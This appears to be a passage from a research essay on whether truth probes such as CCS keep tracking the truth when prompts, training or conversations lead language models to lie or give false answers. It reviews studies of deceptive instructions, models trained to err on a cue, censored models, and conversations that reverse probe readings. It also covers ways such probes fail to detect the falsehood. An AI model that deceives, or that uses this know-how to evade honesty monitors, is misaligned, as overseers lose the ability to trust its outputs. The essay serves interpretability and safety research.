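| Questions | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Probe and output disagree | 228 | 35 | 263 |
| Output false in those cases | 116 | 30 | 146 |

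The output is false in about 56% of the disagreements, or 48% if CCS is right in only 42% of the disagreements on ordinary prompts. Disagreement is still informative, since only about 18% of all outputs are false. But only 35 of the 263 disagreements, or 13%, involve a misleading prompt, so most of the false answers that the probe helps find are mistakes UnifiedQA would have made anyway. Misleading prompts would account for half the disagreements only if they made up about a quarter of all prompts.

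The disagreement rate could be more useful for a batch of questions than for a single one. We would expect about 24 disagreements in 100 ordinary questions and about 70 in 100 questions with Ask Prefix. Chance would almost never produce such a difference, so a developer could notice it without labels. But the developer could not tell from the rate alone whether the output or the probe had changed.

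When the prompt named the wrong answer, comparing DeBERTa's output with CCS would miss most of the falsehoods. The output was wrong on more than 69% of questions, and CCS was right on fewer than 31%. Even if every correct CCS answer fell on a question the output got wrong, disagreement would reveal less than 45% of the output's errors. CCS and the output must have given the same wrong answer on at least 38% of all questions.

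### Tests on later models

No one appears to have repeated this experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, fitting CCS on ordinary prompts and then testing it on prompts that push the model's output accuracy well below 50%. Several later studies have done something similar to parts of it, mostly with models released in 2024.

Asking for the wrong answer still works on some chat models. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told chat models to be deceptive and to assess simple factual statements incorrectly. Llama 3.1 8B went from 97% correct under a neutral instruction to 10%, and Gemma 2 9B went from 98% to 16%. But Mistral 7B still gave the right answer 92% of the time, and Gemma 2 2B fell to 49%, which looks more like guessing than lying. These results vary more than Long and colleagues suggest when they say that all the models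 they tested readily followed the instruction.

Reversing the output matters even more here than for UnifiedQA, because the opposite of Llama's answers would be right about 90% of the time, leaving a probe little room to do better. For each instruction, Long and colleagues trained new probes to predict the model's output, so their results do not show whether a frozen truth probe would have stayed accurate.

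*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports the closest recent test of a frozen probe. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B a secret value, 0 or 1, and instructed it to tell the truth to an ally and deceive a rival. He used labels to fit a probe on ally prompts under one version of the instruction, then applied it unchanged to rival prompts under 14 other versions. Its AUROC was between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14.

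Probes that he refitted on each version's ally prompts had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000. Under one instruction, Llama deceived the rival about 80% of the time, slightly more often than UnifiedQA gave false answers under Ask Prefix. On those rival prompts, the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the refitted one 0.080, although both were perfect on ally prompts. Reversing the refitted probe's scores would raise its AUROC to 0.920, so it had not lost the information either. Refitting produced the worse result here because, on ally prompts, the true answer is always the one the instruction calls for.

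Jayabahu's probes were supervised, and his prompts stated the secret value. The frozen probe may have detected a copy of that value, whereas UnifiedQA had to infer whether a review was positive. When he applied probes from this task to one where the model had to infer the value, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282 on a version of Gemma 2 9B that he had trained to deceive.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that an existing supervised truth probe performed close to chance when models played characters who hold false beliefs. The probe did much better when it read activations at the end of the model's turn instead of at the last token of the statement. It improved further when the training data also included questions that forced the model to give the opposite answer. However, a developer has to decide what sort of false answer to expect before adding such questions.

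Evidence on unsupervised probes is thinner. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, a 2025 paper on models as judges, Llama 3.1 70B compared pairs of texts from LLMBar, a benchmark with adversarial parts. Unsupervised probes lost accuracy on those parts but were considerably more robust than the model's own answers. This fits the general pattern of the 2023 results, although judging a misleading pair of texts differs from being asked to answer wrongly.

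*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) added an explicit opinion to film-review prompts for six models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. Most of the models' output accuracy changed little, so the comparison has the same weakness as most of the 2022 results. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested CCS on Llama 3.1, but added the misleading features to the data used to fit the probe. The probe may therefore have learned to follow those features, which makes this a different test from using a probe that has never seen the misleading text.

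## Why the answer can change while the probe's reading does not

Text added to a prompt can change a model's answer without changing the CCS probe's answer for at least two reasons. First, CCS compares two texts that both contain the added words, so part of the words' effect cancels out. This follows from the method's arithmetic, but no published experiment seems to have measured how much it contributes. Second, the model's earlier layers may compute whether a statement is true, and the false answer may form only in later layers, so a probe on the earlier layers would miss the change. Experiments support this explanation, though most of them used supervised probes.

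### Effects that cancel within a contrast pair

Before the sigmoid turns it into a probability, the probe's output for a text is a plain score. Write $s^+$ for the score of the text that ends in "Yes" and $s^-$ for the score of the text that ends in "No". CCS answers "yes" exactly when $s^+$ is larger than $s^-$, so a change that affects both scores equally cancels out. If the added words change the two scores by $\delta^+$ and $\delta^-$, the new gap between them is

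$$(s^+ + \delta^+) - (s^- + \delta^-) = (s^+ - s^-) + (\delta^+ - \delta^-)$$

The answer changes from "yes" to "no" only if the added words raise the score for "no", relative to the score for "yes", by more than the original gap between them. The table shows an example with a gap of 2.

| Prompt | Score for "Yes" | Score for "No" | Probability of "yes" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.73 | yes |
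| Added text lowers both scores by 1.5 | −0.3 | −2.3 | 0.67 | yes |
| Added text raises only "No", by 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.46 | no |

In the middle row the probe gives the two texts probabilities of 0.43 and 0.09. These should add up to 1 but add up to only 0.52, so the added words have disturbed the probe badly. Its answer is still right, so a count of right answers would not show the disturbance.

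A request for the incorrect answer contains neither "Yes" nor "No", so it might move both scores by similar amounts. A prefix that names "No" repeats the last word of only one of the two texts, so it might well raise only that text's score. This fits the two extremes of the 2023 results, where a request barely affected CCS on UnifiedQA, while naming the wrong answer made CCS mostly wrong on DeBERTa. But these are different models, and a request such as "What is the incorrect answer?" can also favour one text in the pair, because the text with the false answer fits the request.

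Recomputing the means from the altered prompts would not remove the effect on CCS of a prefix that names the wrong answer. Suppose naming an answer adds 2.5 to the score of the text that ends in it. In a balanced dataset, the wrong answer is "No" for half the questions and "Yes" for the other half, so the mean score rises by 1.25 both for texts ending in "No" and for texts ending in "Yes". Subtracting the new means leaves the named answer 1.25 higher than before and the other answer 1.25 lower, so the gap between them still shifts by 2.5. If the prefix named "No" before every question, subtracting the new means would remove the whole effect.

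So far we have treated the shift as the same for every question, but in a real model it will vary with the review or story that follows the added words. Even if the shifts in a pair's two scores cancel on average, in some pairs they will differ by more than the original gap between the scores, and we would expect CCS to lose the questions it had only narrowly got right. Comparing the scores of individual pairs with and without the added text would test this. We can't tell from the accuracies published in 2022 and 2023 whether the text left the scores unchanged or moved both scores in each pair equally.

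Cancellation can't be the whole explanation. The calibrated zero-shot answer also depends on comparing two scores, so a change that raises both equally doesn't affect it either. When a request made UnifiedQA answer most questions wrongly, it must have changed which answer scored higher on many of them. Cancellation doesn't explain why that change affected the output but hardly affected CCS.

The supervised probe is another reason for doubt. Burns and colleagues gave theirs the two vectors of a pair side by side, with separate weights for each, so a shift shared by both vectors cancels only if training happens to produce opposite weights. But in 2023 the supervised probe stayed more accurate than CCS under misleading prompts. If that probe had the same form as the one Burns and colleagues used, the comparison built into CCS was probably not the main protection against misleading prompts.

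### An early truth and a late answer

A prompt would change the model's answer but not the probe's reading if its effect arose only after the layer that the probe reads. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) looked for a layer after which such an effect arises in eleven language models. They put up to 40 worked examples from the same text-classification task before each question, all with wrong labels. The errors were consistent, so every positive review in a prompt, for instance, was labelled "negative".

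These examples misled GPT-J far more than the absurd prefix of 2022 had. Its accuracy averaged 37.4% over 14 datasets, compared with 65.5% when the labels were right. On tasks with more than two labels, it increasingly chose the particular wrong label that the examples implied, and its rate of doing so had doubled after 40 examples, so it was imitating them and not just confused. The 2022 test had left open which of these was true of UnifiedQA.

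To find where the wrong answer arose, Halawi and colleagues took the hidden state at each layer and applied the model's last step, which turns a hidden state into probabilities for the next token. This technique, called the logit lens, gives the answer the model would have produced if it had stopped at that layer. In the early layers, accuracy was similar whether the examples were right or wrong. In GPT-J, the two accuracies diverged at about layer 14 on all but two datasets. Removing everything after layer 16 raised accuracy with wrong examples from 37.4% to 47.7% and lowered accuracy with right examples by only 1.5 points.

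The ten-point gain is real, but most of the loss in accuracy remains. At layer 16, GPT-J was already 16 points less accurate with wrong examples than with right ones, more than half of the final gap of 28. GPT-J also gained the most of the three models for which Halawi and colleagues tabulate these figures. The same treatment improved accuracy by under three points on GPT2-XL and by less than one on GPT-NeoX, where the gain is within the margin of error.

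Halawi and colleagues had more success in finding what the late layers do. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. Removing only GPT-J's late attention heads helped as much as removing the late layers entirely. They then picked out five heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the current one and make those labels more probable. Disabling these five closed 38.9% of the gap on average, while disabling five random heads did little. The effect carried over to film reviews and news topics, even though they had chosen the heads on a toy task of sorting words into plants, sports and animals. A good part of the false answer therefore comes from late heads copying earlier labels, which would not affect a probe on an earlier layer.

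Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, applied the same idea to a direct instruction to lie. They asked Llama-2-70b-chat whether simple statements were true or false, using only statements that a smaller version of the model had judged correctly and confidently. The 70b model was right over 95% of the time with the best honest instructions, and often less than 5% of the time with the best instructions to lie. To get it to lie this reliably, they had to write the start of its reply themselves, since otherwise it tended to say "False" whether or not the statement was true.

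Campbell and colleagues trained supervised probes on individual attention heads while the model was instructed to be honest and tested them while it was instructed to lie, and vice versa. In the early and middle layers, a fair number transferred with accuracies of up to 90%. After about layer 23, many fell as low as 10%, and the weights of the honest and lying probes pointed in opposite directions. They suggest that the model first estimates whether the statement is true and then negates the estimate, somewhere in layers 19 to 23.

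Probes can only show that information is present, so the researchers also intervened by copying some activations from a run with the honest instruction into a run with the lying instruction. Copying the attention outputs of layers 19 to 23 raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. Copying the outputs of only 46 heads from those layers, fewer than 1% of the model's heads, raised it to 83%. The researchers had selected these heads using a single lying prompt and 50 statements about science. With a differently worded lying prompt, copying the same heads' outputs restored accuracy to between 89% and 99% on all six topics, but with two other prompts, accuracy stayed at about 40% on statements about inventions.

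The intervention does not prove that these heads perform a negation, because the copied activations may have carried the honest answer instead of switching off the lie. It does show that later layers largely follow whatever answer has formed by layer 23. Campbell and colleagues also measured how much each layer's attention contributes directly to the choice between "True" and "False", and found very little before layer 40 and most of it between layers 45 and 75. A probe at layer 35 could therefore give the reversed reading even though it sits well before the layers that write the answer. To avoid this, the probe has to read a layer before the instruction takes effect.

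Neither experiment used contrast pairs, so they are limited evidence about CCS. Both read the activations just before the model answers. A probe fitted there on honest prompts could learn to detect whether the next word will be "True", which matches the truth until the model lies. Campbell and colleagues accept that the reversal might reflect the answer word or the model's intention rather than its estimate of the truth. CCS instead reads the activations after a proposed answer is already in the text, so the next word is not the answer.

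The depth at which CCS reads a model might still explain some of the differences between models in 2022 and 2023. In the 2022 test, CCS read T5 and UnifiedQA at the end of the encoder, so the whole decoder still had to run before the model answered. It read DeBERTa at the last layer, where almost no computation remains. If the 2023 experiment read the same states, this could explain why CCS was stable on T5 and UnifiedQA but failed on DeBERTa, even if T5's truth direction is not unusually prominent. It would also fit the 2022 finding that the prefix lowered CCS's accuracy on UnifiedQA's decoder but not on its encoder.

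### Models trained to answer wrongly on a cue

The most relevant test of depth with CCS itself used models whose training made them unreliable. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained a separate copy of each of eight models on each of 12 datasets. The models had up to 12 billion parameters and included Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B. The training rewarded correct answers when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt, and a particular kind of mistake when the name was "Bob". For example, Bob accepts the answer to an addition problem only if its first digit is one too high. When asked whether one sentence implies another, he answers based on whether the second contains a word like "not".

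Mallen and colleagues fitted probes on Alice's prompts and applied them unchanged to Bob's. These are frozen probes, and the researchers also fixed which side meant "true" on Alice's prompts. They scored each probe by how much of the difference between an untruthful and a truthful reading it recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

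The floor is a probe trained to predict Bob's answers on Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is a probe trained with correct labels on Alice's prompts. Both use the model's last layer and are scored against the correct answers. In the main comparison, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.89. The table shows how much of this gap each frozen probe recovered, first on Bob's prompts in general, and then in a harder version where the probes were fitted only on easy questions and tested only on hard ones.

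| Probe fitted on Alice's prompts | Bob's prompts | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 66% | 54% |
| Top principal component of the pair differences | 66% | 54% |
| Supervised, on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Supervised, on the question alone | 81% | 68% |

For CCS, 66% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.77, compared with 0.85 for the best supervised probe. Both unsupervised methods recovered much of the truth from a model answering as Bob, but a supervised probe on the same pairs did clearly better. Part of CCS's shortfall is not specific to Bob's prompts, because CCS was also a weaker classifier than the supervised probe on Alice's.

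The floor of 0.53 is an average that hides large differences between datasets. On its own, it suggests that Bob's answers reveal almost nothing about the truth, which would make this a better test than UnifiedQA, where reversing the output recovered most of the right answers. But the floor was 0.69 on hard questions about film and product sentiment and 0.26 on hard squaring problems, so reversing Bob's answers to the squaring problems would give 0.74. When the published shares are converted back to AUROC, CCS scores about 0.97 on sentiment, far above the floor, but only 0.64 on squaring, which is worse than reversing the output.

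Supervised probes on middle layers usually kept tracking the truth when Bob's name appeared, while those on later layers sometimes tracked Bob's answers instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend the earliest layer whose AUROC on Alice's prompts exceeds 0.5 by at least 95% as much as the best layer's does. For example, if the best layer scores 0.90, the first layer to reach 0.88 qualifies. The rule requires labels for Alice's prompts but not for Bob's. They adopted it partly because they had seen middle layers transfer better in this same experiment, so the results in the table may slightly overstate how well the probes transfer.

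The later layers still encoded the truth. A probe trained with correct labels on Bob's own prompts reached an AUROC of 0.862 at the last layer, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice. But in late layers, the direction fitted on truthful prompts no longer tracks the truth once the context changes.

Across all layers, CCS rarely followed Bob, and its accuracy on Alice's prompts predicted its accuracy on Bob's well. This is encouraging for CCS, but depth alone doesn't easily explain it, since a late-layer CCS probe should then have gone wrong as the supervised ones did. Mallen and colleagues attribute the difference to the unsupervised methods' bias towards features that don't depend on the context.

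That advantage disappeared when Mallen and colleagues fitted CCS on all the prompts, Alice's and Bob's together. CCS then recovered only 15% of the gap on Bob's hard questions, compared with 54% when they fitted it on Alice's easy ones. They conclude that CCS gained nothing directly from working without labels. A developer would have to know which prompts to trust before fitting the probe.

CCS was also sensitive to the wording of the prompts. The main experiments used one template per dataset. When Mallen and colleagues varied the template at random for Mistral 7B, the share that CCS recovered in the easy-to-hard test fell from 67% to about zero, while the supervised probe's share on the same pairs fell only from 87% to 83%. CCS rose back to 52% when every prompt ended with the same question, which asked whether the statement was factually correct. Real prompts vary at least as much as these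 templates did, so the 66% in the table looks optimistic for CCS in practice.

Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect Bob's prompts without determining the right answer. They recorded a probe's outputs at every layer for Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the pattern across layers was for a new question. With CCS probes, this separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.90, and supervised probes did slightly better. The method would presumably also flag a harmless prompt of an unfamiliar kind.

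CCS may have stayed accurate partly because Bob's training changed the model less at the position CCS reads. The training taught the models to give an answer, but CCS reads the activations after an answer has been added, a position the training never covered. Mallen and colleagues advise caution with the contrast-pair results for this reason. In most experiments, the training also adjusted the weights only slightly, though retraining all the weights gave similar results on average.

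### Models trained to censor

Quirky models, which err when the prompt contains the name Bob, are artificial, and nobody deploys them. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) uses models whose developers trained them to avoid certain subjects. Two Qwen3 models, with 32 billion and 8 billion parameters, often give false accounts of the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, and occasionally give true ones. The question itself triggers the false answer, without any added text in the prompt.

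The knowledge had survived the training. Casademunt and colleagues compared the models' answers with a list of over 1,500 facts taken from an uncensored model and checked with another. Across ten attempts at each question, the smaller model's answers included 26% of the facts. After further training on honest answers about unrelated subjects, they included 73%. The new training data contained none of the facts, so the model must have had them already.

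The evidence from Casademunt and colleagues' probes is much less certain. The probes were supervised, and the study did not test CCS. The researchers fitted them on 306 pairs in which the model gave the same true statement twice, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to give false information. They used the probes to classify the models' answers on censored subjects. The probes did almost as well as asking the model to judge its own answer on the smaller model, but worse on the larger one.

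Casademunt and colleagues take this as further evidence that the models represent the truth of the statements they censor. The training data make that doubtful, because the two halves of each pair differ in the instruction, not in whether the statement is true. A probe could do well on these pairs by detecting that the model has been told to mislead. Consistent with this, the probes were much better at recognising deceptive role-play (AUROCs of about 0.8) than at telling true answers from false ones on TruthfulQA (0.61 on the larger model and 0.53 on the smaller).

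Simply asking the model worked better. When Casademunt and colleagues showed a censored model its own answers as if another model had written them, it judged them nearly as accurately as an uncensored model did. In this case, changing the question is enough to bring out the suppressed knowledge, and a probe's main advantage is that it takes less compute.

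## When the prompt changes what the model represents as true

The argument from misleading prompts assumes that such a prompt changes what a model says but not its knowledge of the right answer. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have examined this assumption on chat models, and in some of them the prompt reverses a truth probe's reading along with the answer. Nearly all the probes in these studies are supervised, so most of the results are only indirect evidence about CCS, but one study also tested CCS.

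Suppose a prompt gets a model to say that sound can travel through a vacuum. The prompt may have changed only the output, while the activations still mark the claim as false in the usual way. Alternatively, a direction in the activations that used to separate true answers from false ones may now separate the answers the prompt calls for from all others. Or the prompt may have changed the model's assessment of the claim, so that the model treats the claim as true when reasoning about related questions. In that case, a probe that marks the claim as true correctly reflects the model's assessment, even though the claim is false.

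| What the prompt changes | Frozen probe | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the output | Still right | None |
| The meaning of the probed direction | Wrong, perhaps reversed | Another direction separates true from false with and without the prompt |
| The model's assessment of the claim | Wrong, perhaps reversed | The model stands by the false claim and reasons from it |

Premise 2 fails only if the prompt changes the model's assessment of what is true. But a change in the direction's meaning is just as damaging to a developer who relies on a frozen probe, and the developer can't tell from the probe's accuracy alone which change occurred.

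### A direction that reverses on "opposite day"

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) reversed a supervised truth probe on Gemma 3 27B, a chat model from Google, with a conversation of three short exchanges. The user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of the real answer to every question. Two sample questions with false answers follow, and one of the answers is that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun.

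The test items resembled CCS contrast pairs, and the researchers read the activations at the answer word. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard supervised classifier, on general questions with no other text in the prompt. They then applied it unchanged to held-out questions after each exchange and summarised the result as a margin:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[ s(q_i, a_i^{\text{true}}) - s(q_i, a_i^{\text{false}}) \right]$$

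Here $s(q, a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$. A question adds a positive amount to the margin when its true answer scores higher than its false one, and the same comparison decides a CCS answer. Because the margin is a sum, it does not give the share of questions the probe gets wrong. If eight questions contribute +1 each and two contribute −5 each, the margin is −2 even though the probe is right on eight of the ten.

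With no conversation, the probe separated true answers from false ones cleanly. Announcing opposite day weakened the separation considerably, and the sample questions then reversed it, so false answers scored higher than true ones. A direction fitted to ethical questions also reversed. Lampinen and colleagues found the same reversals on Qwen3 14B, with more noise.

In the 2023 experiment, a similar request barely affected a frozen CCS probe on UnifiedQA. Both the models and the probes are very different, so we can't say which explains the contrast. But the contrast does show that the 2023 result doesn't extend to frozen truth probes in general.

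Gemma still computed the right answers. Its output accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, and it could hardly have given the opposite of the real answer to so many new questions without first computing the real answer. The probed direction had therefore failed to track the truth. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that it tracked something closer to the behaviour the model treats as correct. In a chat model, that behaviour is normally truthful because developers train such models to answer truthfully.

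They then fixed the probe by refitting it on the general questions with and without the opposite-day conversation, using the true answers as labels in both cases. The new direction separated true from false in both settings, which is good evidence that the opposite-day conversation had changed what the first direction measured, not which answers Gemma represented as true.

The repair depends on labels. Without them, a direction that follows the prescribed answer can have as low a CCS loss as one that follows the truth, because both give the two texts of a pair opposite values. A developer would also have to anticipate the kind of prompt that makes the repair necessary.

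### Information that survives a deceptive instruction

Long and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion about direct instructions to deceive. They fitted separate supervised probes for each instruction on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The probes predicted the answer an instruction called for about as well when it was deceptive as when it was truthful or neutral. With the better of the two probe types, accuracy at Llama's best layer was 80% under the deceptive instruction and 86% under the neutral one. For Gemma, the figures were 87% and 86%.

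The deceptive instruction tells the model to give the opposite of the true answer, so reversing the probe that predicts Llama's instructed answer with 80% accuracy would predict the truth with 80% accuracy. Llama's activations therefore still contain a good deal of linearly readable information about which statements are true, though the direction that encodes it may have changed.

Long and colleagues go further and argue that one boundary in the middle layers predicts the prescribed answer under all three instructions. They conclude that the factual signal is intact and that deception comes from a late change in the choice of answer. But to predict the prescribed answer under both the truthful and deceptive instructions, a single boundary would have to put true statements on one side under the first and on the other side under the second. Its predictions would then depend on the instruction,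 much as those of the first opposite-day probe did. To support their conclusion, they would need to fit a probe under the truthful instruction and show that it still identifies the true statements under the deceptive one.

They also measured how far the instructions moved the activations, using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The truthful and neutral instructions produced nearly identical averages. The deceptive instruction clearly shifted the average, and in Llama the shift was sharpest between layers 10 and 16, close to where the probes were most accurate, so the instruction doesn't affect only the last few layers. But each average covers true and false statements together, so the shift may only reflect that the prompt mentions dishonesty. If the shift is the same for every statement, it doesn't change the difference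 between the activations for true and false statements.

*How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) examined how context changes a model's internal representation of truth, using four chat models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement, the researchers instructed the model either to support it or to refute it, with and without a passage of context. They labelled the factually correct response as true and took the difference between the activations for the true and false responses. They then measured the angle between the difference vectors with and without context.

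In the early layers the two vectors were roughly at right angles. The angle between them shrank in the middle layers, then either stayed level or grew again. Passages that contradicted what the models had presumably learned in training turned the vector further than passages that agreed with it. At the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, contradictory passages turned it 13 to 22 degrees further than irrelevant text did, while passages that agreed turned it between 10 degrees less and 2 degrees more than irrelevant text. Contradiction had a smaller effect on the two smallest models.

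It is tempting to read this as a measurement of how far the truth direction moves, but the angle does not depend on which statements are true. Let $u_0$ be the difference between the "support" and "refute" activations without context, and $u_c$ the same difference with context. The labelled difference is $u$ for a true statement and $-u$ for a false one, so we can write it as $yu$ with $y = \pm 1$. The cosine of the angle is then

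$$\cos\theta = \frac{(y\,u_c)\cdot(y\,u_0)}{\lVert u_c\rVert\,\lVert u_0\rVert} = \frac{u_c\cdot u_0}{\lVert u_c\rVert\,\lVert u_0\rVert}$$

because $y^2 = 1$. Swapping every label leaves the result unchanged. What Adarsh and colleagues measured is how context turns the difference between supporting a claim and refuting it. That is still relevant, because a contrast pair also consists of an affirmed and a rejected answer.

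A turn need not change a probe's answer, so a probe can stay accurate while losing much of its margin. If a frozen probe's direction lay along $u_0$, the gap between its two scores would be proportional to $\lVert u_c\rVert\cos\theta$. An angle of 60 degrees would halve the gap if the vector's length stayed the same, and only an angle above 90 degrees would reverse the answer.

### Conversations that reverse one topic

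The repaired Gemma probe, which stayed accurate under the opposite-day prompt, still failed after longer conversations. Lampinen and colleagues replayed two to the model: an existing conversation with a chatbot about whether it was conscious, and a role-play in which the chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. They tested the probe on general facts and on questions about each conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are conscious experiences).

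The margin did not fall much on general facts during either conversation, but it became negative on the topic of the conversation, meaning the false answers scored higher than the true ones. Gemma's output changed similarly. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness | Chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
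| Model identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

The consciousness results depend on a debatable labelling, since the researchers count denying conscious experience as the factual answer. They included the chakras conversation partly because its questions have less ambiguous answers, and the probe reversed there too.

A poor choice of layer is unlikely to explain these failures. The researchers chose the layer by testing the probe on general questions both before and after the conversation, which a developer might not be able to do. The reversal appeared as soon as true and false became reliably separable, about a third of the way through the model, and persisted through the later layers. Moving the probe to an earlier layer, which helps when a false answer forms late, would therefore not have helped here.

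There was clear evidence that Gemma still knew the facts during opposite day, but no such evidence in the chakras conversation. A model can answer every chakra question wrongly just by agreeing with what the chatbot said earlier, so an accuracy of 0% doesn't show that Gemma still distinguished true claims about chakras from false ones. The same applies to the 2023 prompts that named the wrong answer, since a model can copy that answer without assessing it.

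Lampinen and colleagues interpret the reversals as role-play rather than a change in what the model knows or believes. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the probe's reading switched back and forth with the speaker. When they added to the chakras conversation an exchange in which the chatbot criticised its earlier answers, the margin on chakra questions recovered much of its loss but didn't become positive.

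The framing of the text also seems to matter. After a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the readings for questions on its topic hardly changed. After a story about a conscious language model named Gemma, they changed somewhat more, but still much less than in the conversations. The user had asked for both stories, so they were openly fiction. This fits the role-play explanation, but there were only two stories, and they differed from the conversations in content as well as framing.

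The model's ability to switch quickly in and out of a role is weaker evidence than it seems that the model still assessed the claim as false while playing the role. A prompt doesn't alter the model's weights, so even if it changes the model's assessment of the claim, that change can disappear as soon as the context changes.

An intervention gives some evidence that the direction had changed its meaning. At the token just before the answer, the researchers found a direction that normally pushed Gemma towards "yes" when they added it to the activations. After the chakras conversation, adding it pushed answers on that topic towards "no". After the consciousness conversation it worked as usual, so even this effect varies between conversations. Because the probe read a different token, the experiment doesn't test the probe's own direction.

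Increasing model size does not appear to solve the problem. Gemma 3 12B showed similar but somewhat weaker reversals, and the 4B model showed little change, possibly because it made less use of the conversation.

### CCS after a conversation

In an appendix, Lampinen and colleagues fitted CCS on the middle layer of Gemma 3, using the same question sets as for their supervised probes. This is the closest match to the 2023 experiment on a recent model. They ran it 100 times and kept the 70 runs that classified held-out general facts with at least 90% accuracy when there was no conversation. This selection favours CCS, because a developer without labels could not have discarded the 30 worse runs.

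The selected probes usually did better than chance on every set of questions when the prompt was otherwise empty. After a conversation, they were often at or below chance on questions about its topic, as we would expect from the supervised results. But they were also often below chance on general facts, where the supervised probe had stayed accurate.

The failure on general facts is more serious for the original argument. Gemma's output was right on 95% of those questions after both conversations, but CCS was often wrong. This is the reverse of the UnifiedQA results of 2022 and 2023, where CCS stayed right when the output went wrong. A developer who treated disagreement with the probe as a sign of falsehood would have flagged many true answers.

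Results below chance could mean that the CCS direction had reversed, but they could also occur if the conversations had merely made the probes useless, because accuracies would then scatter around 50% and about half would fall below it. Part of the failure could also come from a constant shift towards "yes" or "no" if the researchers did not recompute the means after each conversation. The appendix does not specify whether they did.

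The data used to fit CCS may also matter. The training set for the repaired supervised probe included opposite-day prompts, and if CCS used the same set, its data mixed two contexts in which Gemma treats the true answer differently. Mallen and colleagues found that mixing reliable and unreliable contexts hurt CCS badly. To measure how much of the failure is due to the conversation itself, researchers could fit CCS only on ordinary prompts, recompute the means and report accuracy after each exchange.

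### Misleading content and unfamiliar text

A probe may fail on a long conversation just because the text is unlike what the probe was fitted on, regardless of the claims in it. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, isolated this effect by changing only the form of true and false statements. They added typos, rearranged the word order and translated the statements into French and Spanish. Across ten models, true and false statements became harder to separate as the text became less predictable to the model.

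The supervised probes were trained as well as tested on the altered text, so the decline means that the information itself had become harder to read, not that a fixed direction no longer fit. The model's own judgement, measured from its output, also got worse. On simple statements given to Llama 3.1 8B, this measure declined about one and a half times as steeply as the linear probe.

Unfamiliar text also changes models' answers when nothing in it contradicts the question. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) placed 100 statements about invented places before questions about real cities. Across 21 models, the median model stopped accepting about half of the true statements it had previously accepted as true. When the added statements were about places from well-known fiction instead, the median was 27%.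 Some of the change may be due to the answer format, which included "neither true nor false", an option that would have suited the invented statements.

In the same study, supervised probes withdrew fewer than 8% of their judgements. Dies and colleagues relabelled the invented statements as true in the probe's training data, refitted the probe and applied it to the original activations, which involved no misleading context. The result is therefore not strong evidence that probes resist such context, and the two percentages measure different things.

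The content of the conversation explains the reversal of Gemma's supervised probe much better than the conversation's unfamiliar form does. Unfamiliar form would normally move a probe's accuracy towards chance. Here, false answers scored consistently higher than true ones on chakra questions, while general facts in the same conversation were unaffected. Unfamiliar form is still plausibly part of the explanation for CCS, which also failed on general facts.

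### Playing a historical figure

Prompts that assign a role do not always reverse a truth probe. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B as they played 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie. It compared false claims that the character would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible ether, with false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Because both kinds of claim are false, a difference in the probe's output between them can't come from whether they are true.

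For characters set up by a prompt, the researchers used a supervised probe fitted on the unmodified model and left it frozen. They measured how each kind of claim's average score changed when the model took on the character, and subtracted one change from the other:

$$\text{protection gap} = \Delta_{\text{believed}} - \Delta_{\text{rejected}}$$

Llama answered every identity question in character when the system prompt, the text that sets up a chat model's behaviour, described the character. The protection gap was +0.86 and was positive for all 15 characters. When 32 biographical questions and answers replaced the description, the gap was +0.46, though Llama took on the identity in only about half of its answers.

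So the role shifted the probe's readings toward the character's beliefs. But the gap is 0.86 in the probe's raw score, and a change of that size need not take a claim from false to true. The false claims that the character believed still scored close to the other false claims. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that prompting changes what the model says but has little effect on how it represents truth. Of the recent studies, theirs comes closest to supporting premise 2.

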